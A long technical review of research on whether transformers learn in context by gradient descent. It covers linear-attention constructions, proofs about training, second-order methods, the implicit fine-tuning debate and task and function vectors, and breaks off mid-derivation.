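Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simple way for an attention layer to learn a linear function. Suppose a learner starts with weights of zero and measures its error on the demonstrations by

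$$L(w) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

The gradient is $\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i$, which equals $-\sum_i y_i x_i$ when $w = 0$. One step of size $\eta$ against the gradient gives the weights $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is then

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \sum_i \underbrace{(x_i \cdot x_q)}_{\text{key}\,\cdot\,\text{query}}\; \underbrace{\eta\, y_i}_{\text{value}}$$

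An attention head computes this if its query is $x_q$, its keys are the inputs $x_i$, its values are the scaled labels $\eta y_i$, and it omits the softmax, which makes it linear attention. The construction also requires each demonstration to be a single token that holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The query token holds $x_q$ and a zero in place of the label.

The demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule $y = 2x$, so the right answer for the query 3 is 6. The gradient at weight 0 is $-(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = -10$, so one step of size 0.1 raises the weight to 1, and the prediction is 3. In the attention form, the first demonstration contributes $(1 \cdot 3) \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.6$ and the second contributes $(2 \cdot 3) \times 0.1 \times 4 = 2.4$, which also add up to 3.

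The second step depends on the errors left after the first, so the construction subtracts each token's new prediction from its label. Each demonstration token then holds its remaining error, and the query token holds its prediction with a minus sign. A second layer with the same weights takes the next step.

| Number in the label's place | At the start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
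| Demonstration with $x = 1$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration with $x = 2$ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Query with $x = 3$ | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |

After two layers the prediction is 4.5, the same as from two steps of gradient descent, which bring the weight to 1.5. No token ever holds the weight itself, because the network changes the data instead. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the demonstrations, so the step size in their formula would be 0.2 here.)

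Least squares divides 10, the sum of $x_i y_i$, by 5, the sum of $x_i^2$, to get the weight 2 in one step. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) points out that attention naturally multiplies but does not divide, and that gradient descent does the division implicitly by repeated multiplication and addition. In the example, the weight goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, approaching 2.

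The derivation proves that suitable weights exist, and other researchers have proved the same for more complicated methods. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, showed how a transformer with softmax attention and feedforward networks could take a gradient step on one example, or add one example to an exact ridge regression solution. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives constructions for least squares, ridge regression and Lasso. The claim that training finds such weights is separate, and needs evidence from trained networks or proofs about training. It is also stronger than the claim that a trained network's outputs agree with those of an algorithm.

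### Comparing trained networks with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the second claim on a network with one linear attention layer. They trained it on prompts with ten demonstrations and ten-number inputs, then compared it with their construction, set to the best step size for these tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the two gave almost the same predictions, which changed in almost the same way when the query changed.

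They acknowledged that different algorithms could produce this agreement, so they also compared the weights. Multiplying one of the layer's matrices by a factor and dividing another by it leaves the output unchanged, so they first corrected for scale. The trained matrices then closely matched the constructed ones on visual inspection. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a network with the same loss as either.

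The trained layer and gradient descent with its fixed step size also failed in the same way when the range of the inputs was widened. The researchers then applied the layer up to 50 times in a row, although they had trained it to be applied only once. After they reduced the size of the updates by a quarter, its loss fell in step with that of gradient descent. This is strong evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent, though only for one linear layer on noiseless linear problems.

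Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. If it is 100 times as steep in one direction, a step size that suits that direction removes only 1% of the error in the shallow one, and cutting that error to a hundredth takes about 460 steps. The trained networks matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

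$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\, x_j$$

Here $X$ contains all the demonstrated inputs, and $\gamma$ is a number that the researchers tuned. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions in which they vary most, which evens out the steepness. The match was less complete than for one layer. With five separate layers, the predictions agreed almost perfectly, but simply averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked.

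The construction also differs considerably from an ordinary transformer. A single attention head with softmax could not match a gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because for small $z$ the exponential $e^z$ is about $1 + z$, and one head can cancel the unwanted 1 in the other. The trained weights showed this cancellation. When inputs and labels were separate tokens, as they are in text, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step, not two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before the loss dropped, and von Oswald and colleagues concluded that this layer was joining each input to its label. A previous-token head supports an induction head in much the same way.

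They called their trained networks mesa-optimizers, a term from 2019 for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network. They also suggested that language models learn from their prompts in a similar way, but they had tested only small networks on regression.

### How the match depends on depth and noise

Akyürek and colleagues used ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and separate tokens for inputs and outputs. They first treated each network as a black box and asked which known method best predicted its answers.

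A 16-layer network trained on noiseless problems with eight-number inputs agreed closely with least squares for almost any number of examples. With fewer than eight examples, many different weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Least squares gives the one with the smallest norm, and the network's answers were consistent with that vector.

With noisy labels, fitting the examples exactly is no longer best. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the true weights come from a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$, the best possible estimate is

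$$\hat w = \Big(X^\top X + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where each row of $X$ is one demonstrated input. This is ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the noise. If both variances are 1 in the earlier example, the weight is 10/(5 + 1), or 1.67, and the prediction is 5 instead of 6. At every noise level that Akyürek and colleagues tried, the ridge penalty that best described the network was the one that is optimal for that level. Because ridge regression is also Bayesian, implicit Bayesian inference and implicit optimization can predict the same answers on this problem, and outputs alone cannot show which description is better.

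The method a network matched depended on its depth. On noiseless problems, a one-layer network came closest to one step of gradient descent, though even that match was poor. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that limited capacity determines which algorithm a network learns. The results could also mean that all the networks approximate the best answer and that shallow ones do it less accurately.

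Probes are small networks trained to recover a given quantity from another network's activations. In one transformer, they recovered the sum of $y_i x_i$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. They did much worse on a control network that had learned to use the same fixed weights on every prompt. The order fits an algorithm that first collects the sum and then solves for the weights. But gradient descent and the exact formula both use that sum, and a probe can find a quantity in the activations that the network itself doesn't use.

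Probing also showed that the trained networks encoded the quantities nonlinearly, unlike the researchers' own constructions. For eight-number inputs, the networks came close to ridge regression with vectors of only 16 entries. The construction for exact ridge regression needs vectors whose length grows with the square of the input's length, so the networks were probably using a method that needs smaller vectors.

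### What training provably finds

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out the best possible weights for one linear attention layer. They proved that the training loss is lowest when the layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which means gradient descent with a separate step size for each direction of the input. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ in direction $i$ and a prompt has $n$ demonstrations, the step size is

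$$\frac{1}{\left(1 + \frac1n\right)\lambda_i + \frac1n \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

Suppose the inputs have two directions, with variances 4 and 1. With very many demonstrations, the step sizes are 0.25 and 1, which compensates exactly for the difference in variance. With ten demonstrations, they are about 0.20 and 0.63, so the layer adjusts its prediction less when it has little data. If the variances are equal, the result is von Oswald and colleagues' construction up to a constant factor.

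A proof about the best weights does not show that training reaches them, because the loss surface has a complicated shape and training could get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, closed this gap for one linear layer. They studied gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on an unlimited supply of prompts. From a suitable random starting point, it always reaches a best solution. The trained layer then predicts

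$$\hat y = x_q^\top\, \Gamma^{-1} \Big(\frac1M \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big), \qquad \Gamma = \Big(1 + \frac1N\Big)\Lambda + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}\, I$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt, $M$ is the number in the test prompt, and $\Lambda$ describes how the training inputs vary, with $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ the sum of the variances. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ holds the step sizes that Ahn and colleagues found. The part in brackets is the average of $y_i x_i$, one of the simple methods that Garg and colleagues had compared with a 12-layer transformer and found to be much worse.

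The formula shows which part of the prediction comes from the prompt and which from training. The average comes from the prompt. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$ is in-weights learning, because training fixes it once for all prompts. Zhang and colleagues derived several consequences:

- The layer copes with new weights, noisy labels and even nonlinear functions. With long enough prompts in training and testing, it comes close to the best linear prediction.
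- Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/M + 1/N^2$, so longer test prompts alone can't remove all of it.
- It fails when the inputs vary differently from those in training. If every input in a long test prompt is twice as large as in training, the average of $y_i x_i$ becomes four times as large, and so does the estimated weight.

Least squares would handle the larger inputs, because it uses the prompt to calculate how they vary. Training a single linear layer on prompts with many kinds of variation did not fix the problem. Larger transformers with ordinary attention were more robust, especially when trained on such varied prompts.

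Researchers have proved less about deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues proved that $L$ linear layers can carry out $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and that some of the points where the gradient of the loss is zero correspond to such algorithms. They did not prove that these points are the best solutions at every depth or that training reaches them. In their experiments with three layers, the trained weights had the predicted structure and a loss close to zero. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues proved more about a network that applies the same linear layer several times, in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (2024). With enough demonstrations, the network's best weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent each time the layer is applied. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, they also proved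 that training gets close to those weights.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies one attention layer with several softmax heads and finds that with at least two heads, the layer learns an approximate form of gradient descent with a correction for bias. That fits the cancellation between two heads that von Oswald and colleagues saw in their trained weights. The softmax layer also handled prompts longer than those in training more readily than linear attention did.

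### Second-order methods in deeper networks

The proofs that training reaches gradient descent all concern a single pass through one layer, so a 12-layer network could learn a different algorithm. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that deeper transformers do something closer to Newton's method. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods such as Newton's also use its curvature, or how fast the slope changes.

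Their main comparison was iterative Newton, which improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

In the earlier example, $S$ is 5 and $X^\top y$ is 10. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the first weight is 1, the same as after one step of gradient descent. The next value of $M$ is 0.2 − 0.05, or 0.15, and the next is 0.1875. The table compares the predictions for the query 3, for which the right answer is 6.

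| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error, while each Newton update squares the relative error, reducing it from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16 to 1/256. Gradient descent therefore needs exponentially more steps than Newton's method to reach a very small error.

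Fu and colleagues trained the same 12-layer network as Garg and colleagues on the same linear problems. To see how its answer developed from layer to layer, they froze the network and trained a new output step for each layer. They then found how many Newton iterations or gradient steps gave errors most like each layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

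A harder test used inputs whose variance was 100 times as large in half of the directions as in the other half, with the directions changing from prompt to prompt. No fixed set of step sizes can suit all such prompts. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to do as well. This is strong evidence that the transformer does not run plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

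The evidence for Newton's method in particular is weaker. Predictions also improved across the layers about as fast as with BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, and Fu and colleagues claimed only that transformers approximate some second-order method. Their new output steps show what could be read from each layer, but the next layer may use something different. They also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations, but this proof, like the other constructions, does not show that the trained network does so.

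Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. GD++ corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues mention later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, trained linear attention-only transformers to fill in missing blocks of matrices. They extracted the same update rule in three settings and proved that it converges at a second-order rate when the network has access to all the data. Calling such a rule improved gradient descent or a second-order method is partly a matter of terminology, but the results of both von Oswald's and Fu's groups rule out plain gradient descent in deeper networks.

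Architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same task, and the LSTMs had much larger errors than transformers and fitted recent examples better than early ones. They thought an LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn from the examples one at a time, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at all of them.

### When matching outputs is not enough

An algorithm should keep working when the inputs change, and it should become more precise with more steps. Trained transformers often fall short on both counts. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that the squared error of transformers on least-squares problems stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. The networks also had trouble learning to multiply numbers precisely. An error of $10^{-5}$ would look near-perfect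 in most of the comparisons above. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes. The architecture may be unable to express a precise algorithm, or training may fail to find one.

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) argue that transformers do not learn a general least-squares procedure, because their accuracy depends on how closely the test prompts match the training distribution. Garg and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their network when they multiplied the input values by three.

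Another way to compare algorithms is to change a prompt so that one predictor gives a badly wrong answer, then test whether the same prompt causes a similar error in another. If a transformer ran gradient descent or least squares, attacks on the transformer should also work on that algorithm, and vice versa. Anwar et al. (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, found that attacks transfer poorly between transformers and either one-step gradient descent or least squares. Their results also suggest that transformers with the same architecture and training recipe can learn different algorithms for the same task, so a close match between one trained network and a textbook method may not hold for another network trained the same way.

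## Do language models run gradient descent on their prompts? The dispute since 2022

The regression experiments used small networks trained on prompts full of numbers. Nobody trained GPT-3 that way, so the claim that it learns from demonstrations by gradient descent needs its own evidence. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to provide that evidence in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, first released in December 2022, the same month as von Oswald and colleagues' regression results. They argued that attention to demonstrations has the same form as a change to the model's weights, and they called in-context learning implicit fine-tuning. By in-context learning they meant few-shot text classification.

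### Attention written as a weight update

Suppose gradient descent trains a single matrix $W_0$ on inputs $x_i$. Each step adds the product of an error signal $e_i$ and the input. The error signal is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output, multiplied by minus the step size. For a new input $x$, the trained matrix gives

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

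The last sum is linear attention with $x$ as the query, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues applied this in the opposite direction. They left out the softmax and split an attention head's output into a part from the query's own tokens and a part from the demonstration tokens, which have keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$. For a query vector $q$, the output is

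$$W_{\text{zero}}\,q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(W_{\text{zero}} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

Without demonstrations, the head would apply the matrix $W_{\text{zero}}$, so the demonstrations act like an update to that matrix. Dai and colleagues called the values "meta-gradients" by analogy with the error signals in gradient descent.

The analogy treats value vectors as error signals, but the algebra does not prove that they are. An error signal depends on how wrong the current prediction is, while a value vector is only a learned transformation of a token. In the earlier example with the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), values of 0.2 and 0.4 moved the weight from 0 to 1, towards the right answer of 2. Values of −0.2 and −0.4 satisfy the same equation but would move the weight to −1. Whether attention reduces the error on the demonstrations therefore depends on which values a trained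 model computes, and only experiments can show that.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on six classification datasets, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations. They fine-tuned on the same demonstrations in the same order, taking one gradient step on each and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then measured how similar the two methods' effects were. Two of their measures use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

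| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the questions corrected by fine-tuning that demonstrations also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Cosine similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention to the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
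| Rank correlation of attention to demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

The figures in the first row look impressive mainly because the prompted models were right so often. With demonstrations, the larger model correctly classified 95.0% of all film reviews and 96.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected. The corresponding figures were 80.3% and 84.4% for news topics, and 90.3% and 87.6% for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The overlap was far above the overall accuracy on only two datasets, one of which had just 56 questions.

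The methods also differed in accuracy. Averaged over the six datasets, the larger model scored 54.4% with neither method, 67.5% after fine-tuning and 76.5% with demonstrations. If prompting is a kind of fine-tuning, it worked much better than the kind used in the experiment. The other three measures are well above their baselines but far from 1.

As further support, Dai and colleagues borrowed momentum, which speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients. They added a running average of the value vectors to attention and trained a model with 350 million parameters. It averaged 54.7% accuracy on six few-shot tasks, compared with 51.9% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The running average also gives recent tokens more influence, which they noted was already known to help language models, so the gain does not depend on the analogy with gradients.

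### Assumptions about training, weights and order

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguished the claim that a transformer can have weights that carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text do so on any task. It argued that the regression studies support only the first claim, because the networks in those studies were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on.

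They also compared the hand-built weights with those of real models. The construction in von Oswald and colleagues' regression paper would require more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weak, since a network could store the same computation in rotated coordinates with hardly any zeros. Their point about the step size is harder to answer. The construction divides it by the number of demonstrations, and nobody had explained how a language model would learn to do this.

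They also made a more general argument, based on the order of the demonstrations. If an algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning, reordering the demonstrations must change its answers exactly as much as it changes the model's. Batch gradient descent averages the gradients, so order doesn't affect its answers, but it does affect those of language models. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) replied in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that taking one step per example, as Dai and colleagues had done, removes the contradiction.

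Shen and colleagues had tested two such sequential methods. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from a news classification task in ten different orders, and the prompted model's output probabilities varied considerably more than those of the fine-tuned versions. That counts against the methods and step sizes they tried, but it doesn't rule out every sequential method, because larger steps make the order matter more.

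Shen and colleagues also compared the models' outputs. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight demonstrations, changing either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those of the prompted model. These lists differed more than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49% on four datasets, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 65% to 75%, comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. But these runs made 200 passes over the data, and Shen and colleagues attributed the poor results to overfitting. Dai and colleagues had made a single pass, so the two groups tested different versions of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

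### What untrained models score

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output vector to length 1 before calculating how much it changed. Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations, and suppose that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each with three times the squared length of $z$. Both results are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

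$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4 even though $r$ and $r'$ are unrelated. Dai and colleagues reported scores of 0.186 and 0.225, both below 1/4. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average score for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They then applied the measures to models with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. They also changed the measure of attention weights to compare the changes made by prompting and fine-tuning instead of the weights themselves. The table shows the scores averaged over five datasets.

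| Model | Changes to attention outputs | Changes to attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for trained embeddings and normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

On attention outputs, the untrained models scored at least as high as the trained one, so similarity of this size cannot be a sign of a learning algorithm acquired in training. It probably arises because prompting and fine-tuning send the same demonstrations through the same architecture. The results for attention weights were more mixed. The trained model scored highest on average, but the entirely random one scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

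Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a layer's gradient also depends on all the layers after it. They tried a version of gradient descent without this mismatch, in which each layer predicts the next token itself and learns only from that prediction's error. Similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights, averaged over six datasets. They still considered these scores low and could not rule out that the new method scored higher only because its updates were larger.

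Part of the dispute is about what "gradient descent" refers to. In the regression studies, it adjusts a small function, such as a line through the demonstrated points, which the network represents in its activations. Dai and colleagues meant gradient descent on the language model's own billions of weights. Deutch and colleagues criticized this second version, and their results don't settle the first.

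### Transformers trained only to predict sequences

One gap between the regression networks and GPT was the training objective, and von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tried to close it. They trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do, instead of answering a query after a set of input-output pairs. Each element $s_t$ is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix multiplies each element to give the next one, with some noise added, and every sequence has a new matrix. To predict well, the network has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far. One way is to choose the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

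$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12 \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

Here in-context learning means that prediction error falls as the sequence gets longer, which is close to what Kaplan and colleagues measured in text.

A single linear attention layer learned to take one gradient step on $L_t$ almost exactly, provided that each token already contained the current and previous elements. Ordinary transformers with softmax attention learned to combine these elements in their first layer, much as a previous-token head does. Their error then fell along the sequence almost exactly as it does for a known algorithm that evens out the scale of the inputs step by step before taking a gradient step. The match is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer.

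They also tested whether the later layers worked like induction heads, which would need a sharp softmax to pick out one matching element. But when they replaced the softmax attention in any layer after the first with linear attention, the error hardly changed for inputs with enough dimensions. In many dimensions, no earlier element is very similar to the current one, so matching works badly, but estimating the matrix still works well.

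After this training, the transformers could also learn from regression demonstrations, a format they had never seen. Their error rose briefly before it fell. The first layer joined every neighbouring pair of tokens, so with ten demonstrations the network learned from ten correct pairs and nine false ones, each linking a label to the next, unrelated input. When the researchers trained a special separator token to put between the demonstrations, the error dropped considerably. Xie and colleagues had seen a similar early loss of accuracy in their artificial data and blamed the unnatural format of the prompt.

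These results show that next-token training can produce an optimizer without any training on few-shot prompts. But each training sequence followed a linear rule with its own matrix, so estimating that matrix helped the model predict the next token. This kind of estimation may not help with web text. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that the phenomenon still needed study outside their controlled setting.

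### An exact identity for transformer blocks

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a version of the weight-update idea that needs no approximation and holds with softmax attention. They looked at the feedforward network that follows each attention layer. Suppose that for some token the attention layer passes on the vector $a$ when there is no context, and $a + \delta$ when there is. If $W$ is the first matrix of the feedforward network, then

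$$W(a+\delta) = Wa + W\delta\,\frac{a^\top a}{\|a\|^2} = \Big(W + \frac{W\delta\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}\Big)a$$

The middle step only multiplies $W\delta$ by 1. The right side is the calculation without context, using a changed matrix. The change has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single vector. The rest of the feedforward network receives the same input either way, so its output is the same. A second change, to a bias term, accounts for the attention output that the block adds directly to the running vector. Applying both changes layer by layer reproduces the output of a whole network, and in a ten-layer transformer the results agreed to about one part in a million.

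Take single numbers as an example, with $W = 2$, $a = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. With context, the result is $2 \times 4 = 8$. The weight change is $2 \times 1 \times 3/9 = 2/3$, and the new weight gives the same result without context, since $(2 + 2/3) \times 3 = 8$. For another token with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the weight change is 2. The new weights therefore differ from token to token, whereas fine-tuning produces the same weights for every input.

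### Whether the identity explains learning

Dherin and colleagues note that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. An untrained network satisfies it but learns nothing from its prompt, so the identity cannot explain why demonstrations improve a trained model's answers. A similarity score that random models also reach could not explain this either.

Calculating the change to $W$ also requires $\delta$, the effect of the context on the attention output, so the calculation does not explain how the attention layer produces that effect. Many other changes to $W$ would give the same output. Dherin and colleagues chose the smallest, but the network does not select one. They say the update is implicit, meaning that the hardware never computes it.

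They also described the weight changes as a form of gradient descent that takes one step for each token added to the context. Any sequence of numbers can be described as gradient descent. For example, 5, 3, 10 is gradient descent with a step size of 1, on the loss $2w$ in the first step and $-7w$ in the second. They acknowledge this in a remark and say that their description is informative because of the particular form of the gradient, which measures how much each new token changes the attention output.

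Their other results are more informative about learning because they could have turned out differently, although none of the experiments used a language model. With linear attention and suitable weights, the implicit update is one gradient step on the squared error of the demonstrations. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and both reduced the error at a similar rate. They also fitted a single fixed change to as many as 100 queries at once, and in a one-layer regression model it approximated the effect of the context on new queries too.

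Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the identity to the designs of current open models, which have no bias terms. They tested it on two versions of Google's Gemma 3. With changed weights and no prompt, the models produced nearly the same probabilities as the original models did with the prompt. But the procedure first runs the model on the full prompt, records the activations in every layer, and solves for weights that reproduce them, then repeats this for each new token. Its success confirms the algebra and the numerical method but provides no independent evidence about how the model uses a prompt.

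Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extended the comparison to reinforcement learning in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, which studies prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts with a score for each. They constructed attention weights that combine the attempts in proportion to their scores, as a standard reinforcement-learning update does, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In trained language models, attention to an attempt correlated strongly with its score, but a model that simply attends to good examples would show the same correlation.

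*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) works in the opposite direction, trying to make gradient updates to a model act more like prompting. The attempt suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not already do so.

### Telling gradient descent from other algorithms

The simplest test is to compare a language model's answers with those of a known algorithm, but the model's existing knowledge also affects its answers. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave three language models the demonstrations most similar to each question and compared their answers with those of two simple classifiers. One classifier took a vote among the demonstrations, and the other used logistic regression to represent learning by gradient descent. The language models agreed slightly more often with the vote. With ten demonstrations, however, the classifiers labelled 72% and 73% of film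 reviews correctly, while the language models labelled 90% to 93% correctly, presumably because the language models had learned about sentiment in training. On news topics all five scored 88% or 89%, so there was little disagreement to help distinguish the algorithms.

The gradient descent account more specifically predicts that an unexpected example should change the model more than an expected one, because a gradient step is proportional to the error. Psychologists call this pattern in people the inverse frequency effect. Someone who has just read "gave the girl a book" is more likely to use that construction instead of "gave a book to the girl", and this tendency is stronger when the construction is unusual for the verb. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains that error-driven learning predicts the inverse frequency effect, but a theory in which recently read constructions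 stay active for a while does not. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found the effect in language models, and Narnoli and Surdeanu cite work by Zhou and colleagues that takes it as a sign of implicit learning similar to gradient descent.

The effect is evidence against simple copying, but Bayesian inference predicts it too. Suppose a reader's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen ten sentences with a certain verb. If one of them used the construction, one more example of it raises its estimated probability from 10% to 18%. If nine of them did, the estimate rises only from 90% to 91%. Keeping a running average is also the same as gradient descent on the squared error with a step size of $1/n$ for the $n$th example. Unless someone specifies the step size in advance, the size of the updates cannot distinguish gradient descent from counting.

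Researchers could separate more of the candidates by altering the activations that carry the model's prediction of each label in a few-shot prompt, just before the label appears, and leaving the label itself unchanged. If the model learns from errors, a demonstration should influence the final answer less when the altered prediction agrees with its label, and more when it disagrees. If the model copies labels from similar demonstrations, the alteration should make little difference.

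Such a result would not rule out Newton's method or other algorithms that use errors. To distinguish those from gradient descent, researchers could adapt Fu and colleagues' regression test with unequal input variances. The labels in each prompt would depend on one of two features, and which one would change from prompt to prompt. One feature would vary far more than the other in the model's activations. Gradient descent would be much slower to learn a rule based on the feature that varies less, while Newton's method would learn both rules about equally fast.

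## Function vectors and the dispute over which heads matter, 2023 to 2026

If a language model works out a rule from the demonstrations in its prompt, its activations should contain a representation of that rule. In October 2023, two groups reported finding such a representation and moving it from one prompt to another. Both studied few-shot prompting, mostly on tasks with one-word answers, such as naming a country's capital.

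Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts like "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". They swapped the query "Corn" for an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the model's activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. With neither demonstrations nor the saved activation, the models reached only 10 to 20%.

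Hendel and colleagues called the saved activation a task vector. The model computed this vector before seeing "Corn", so the vector cannot have come from comparing corn with the demonstrated items. This counts against a pure nearest-neighbour account, in which the model copies the labels of the demonstrations most like the query. Hendel and colleagues also gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector from another. When the demonstrations showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalization task, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time.

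### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the representation to particular attention heads. One of their tasks was to give a word's antonym. For the query "fast", the procedure works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct antonym pairs and a query that the model answers correctly. They average each head's output at the last token.
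2. They shuffle the labels in other prompts, so that "hot" might come with "small" and "early" with "dirty". The model now gives "slow" a lower probability.
3. They run a shuffled prompt again, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "slow" rises.
4. They repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average rise.

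For a head $a$ with average output $\bar a$, the rise in step 3 is

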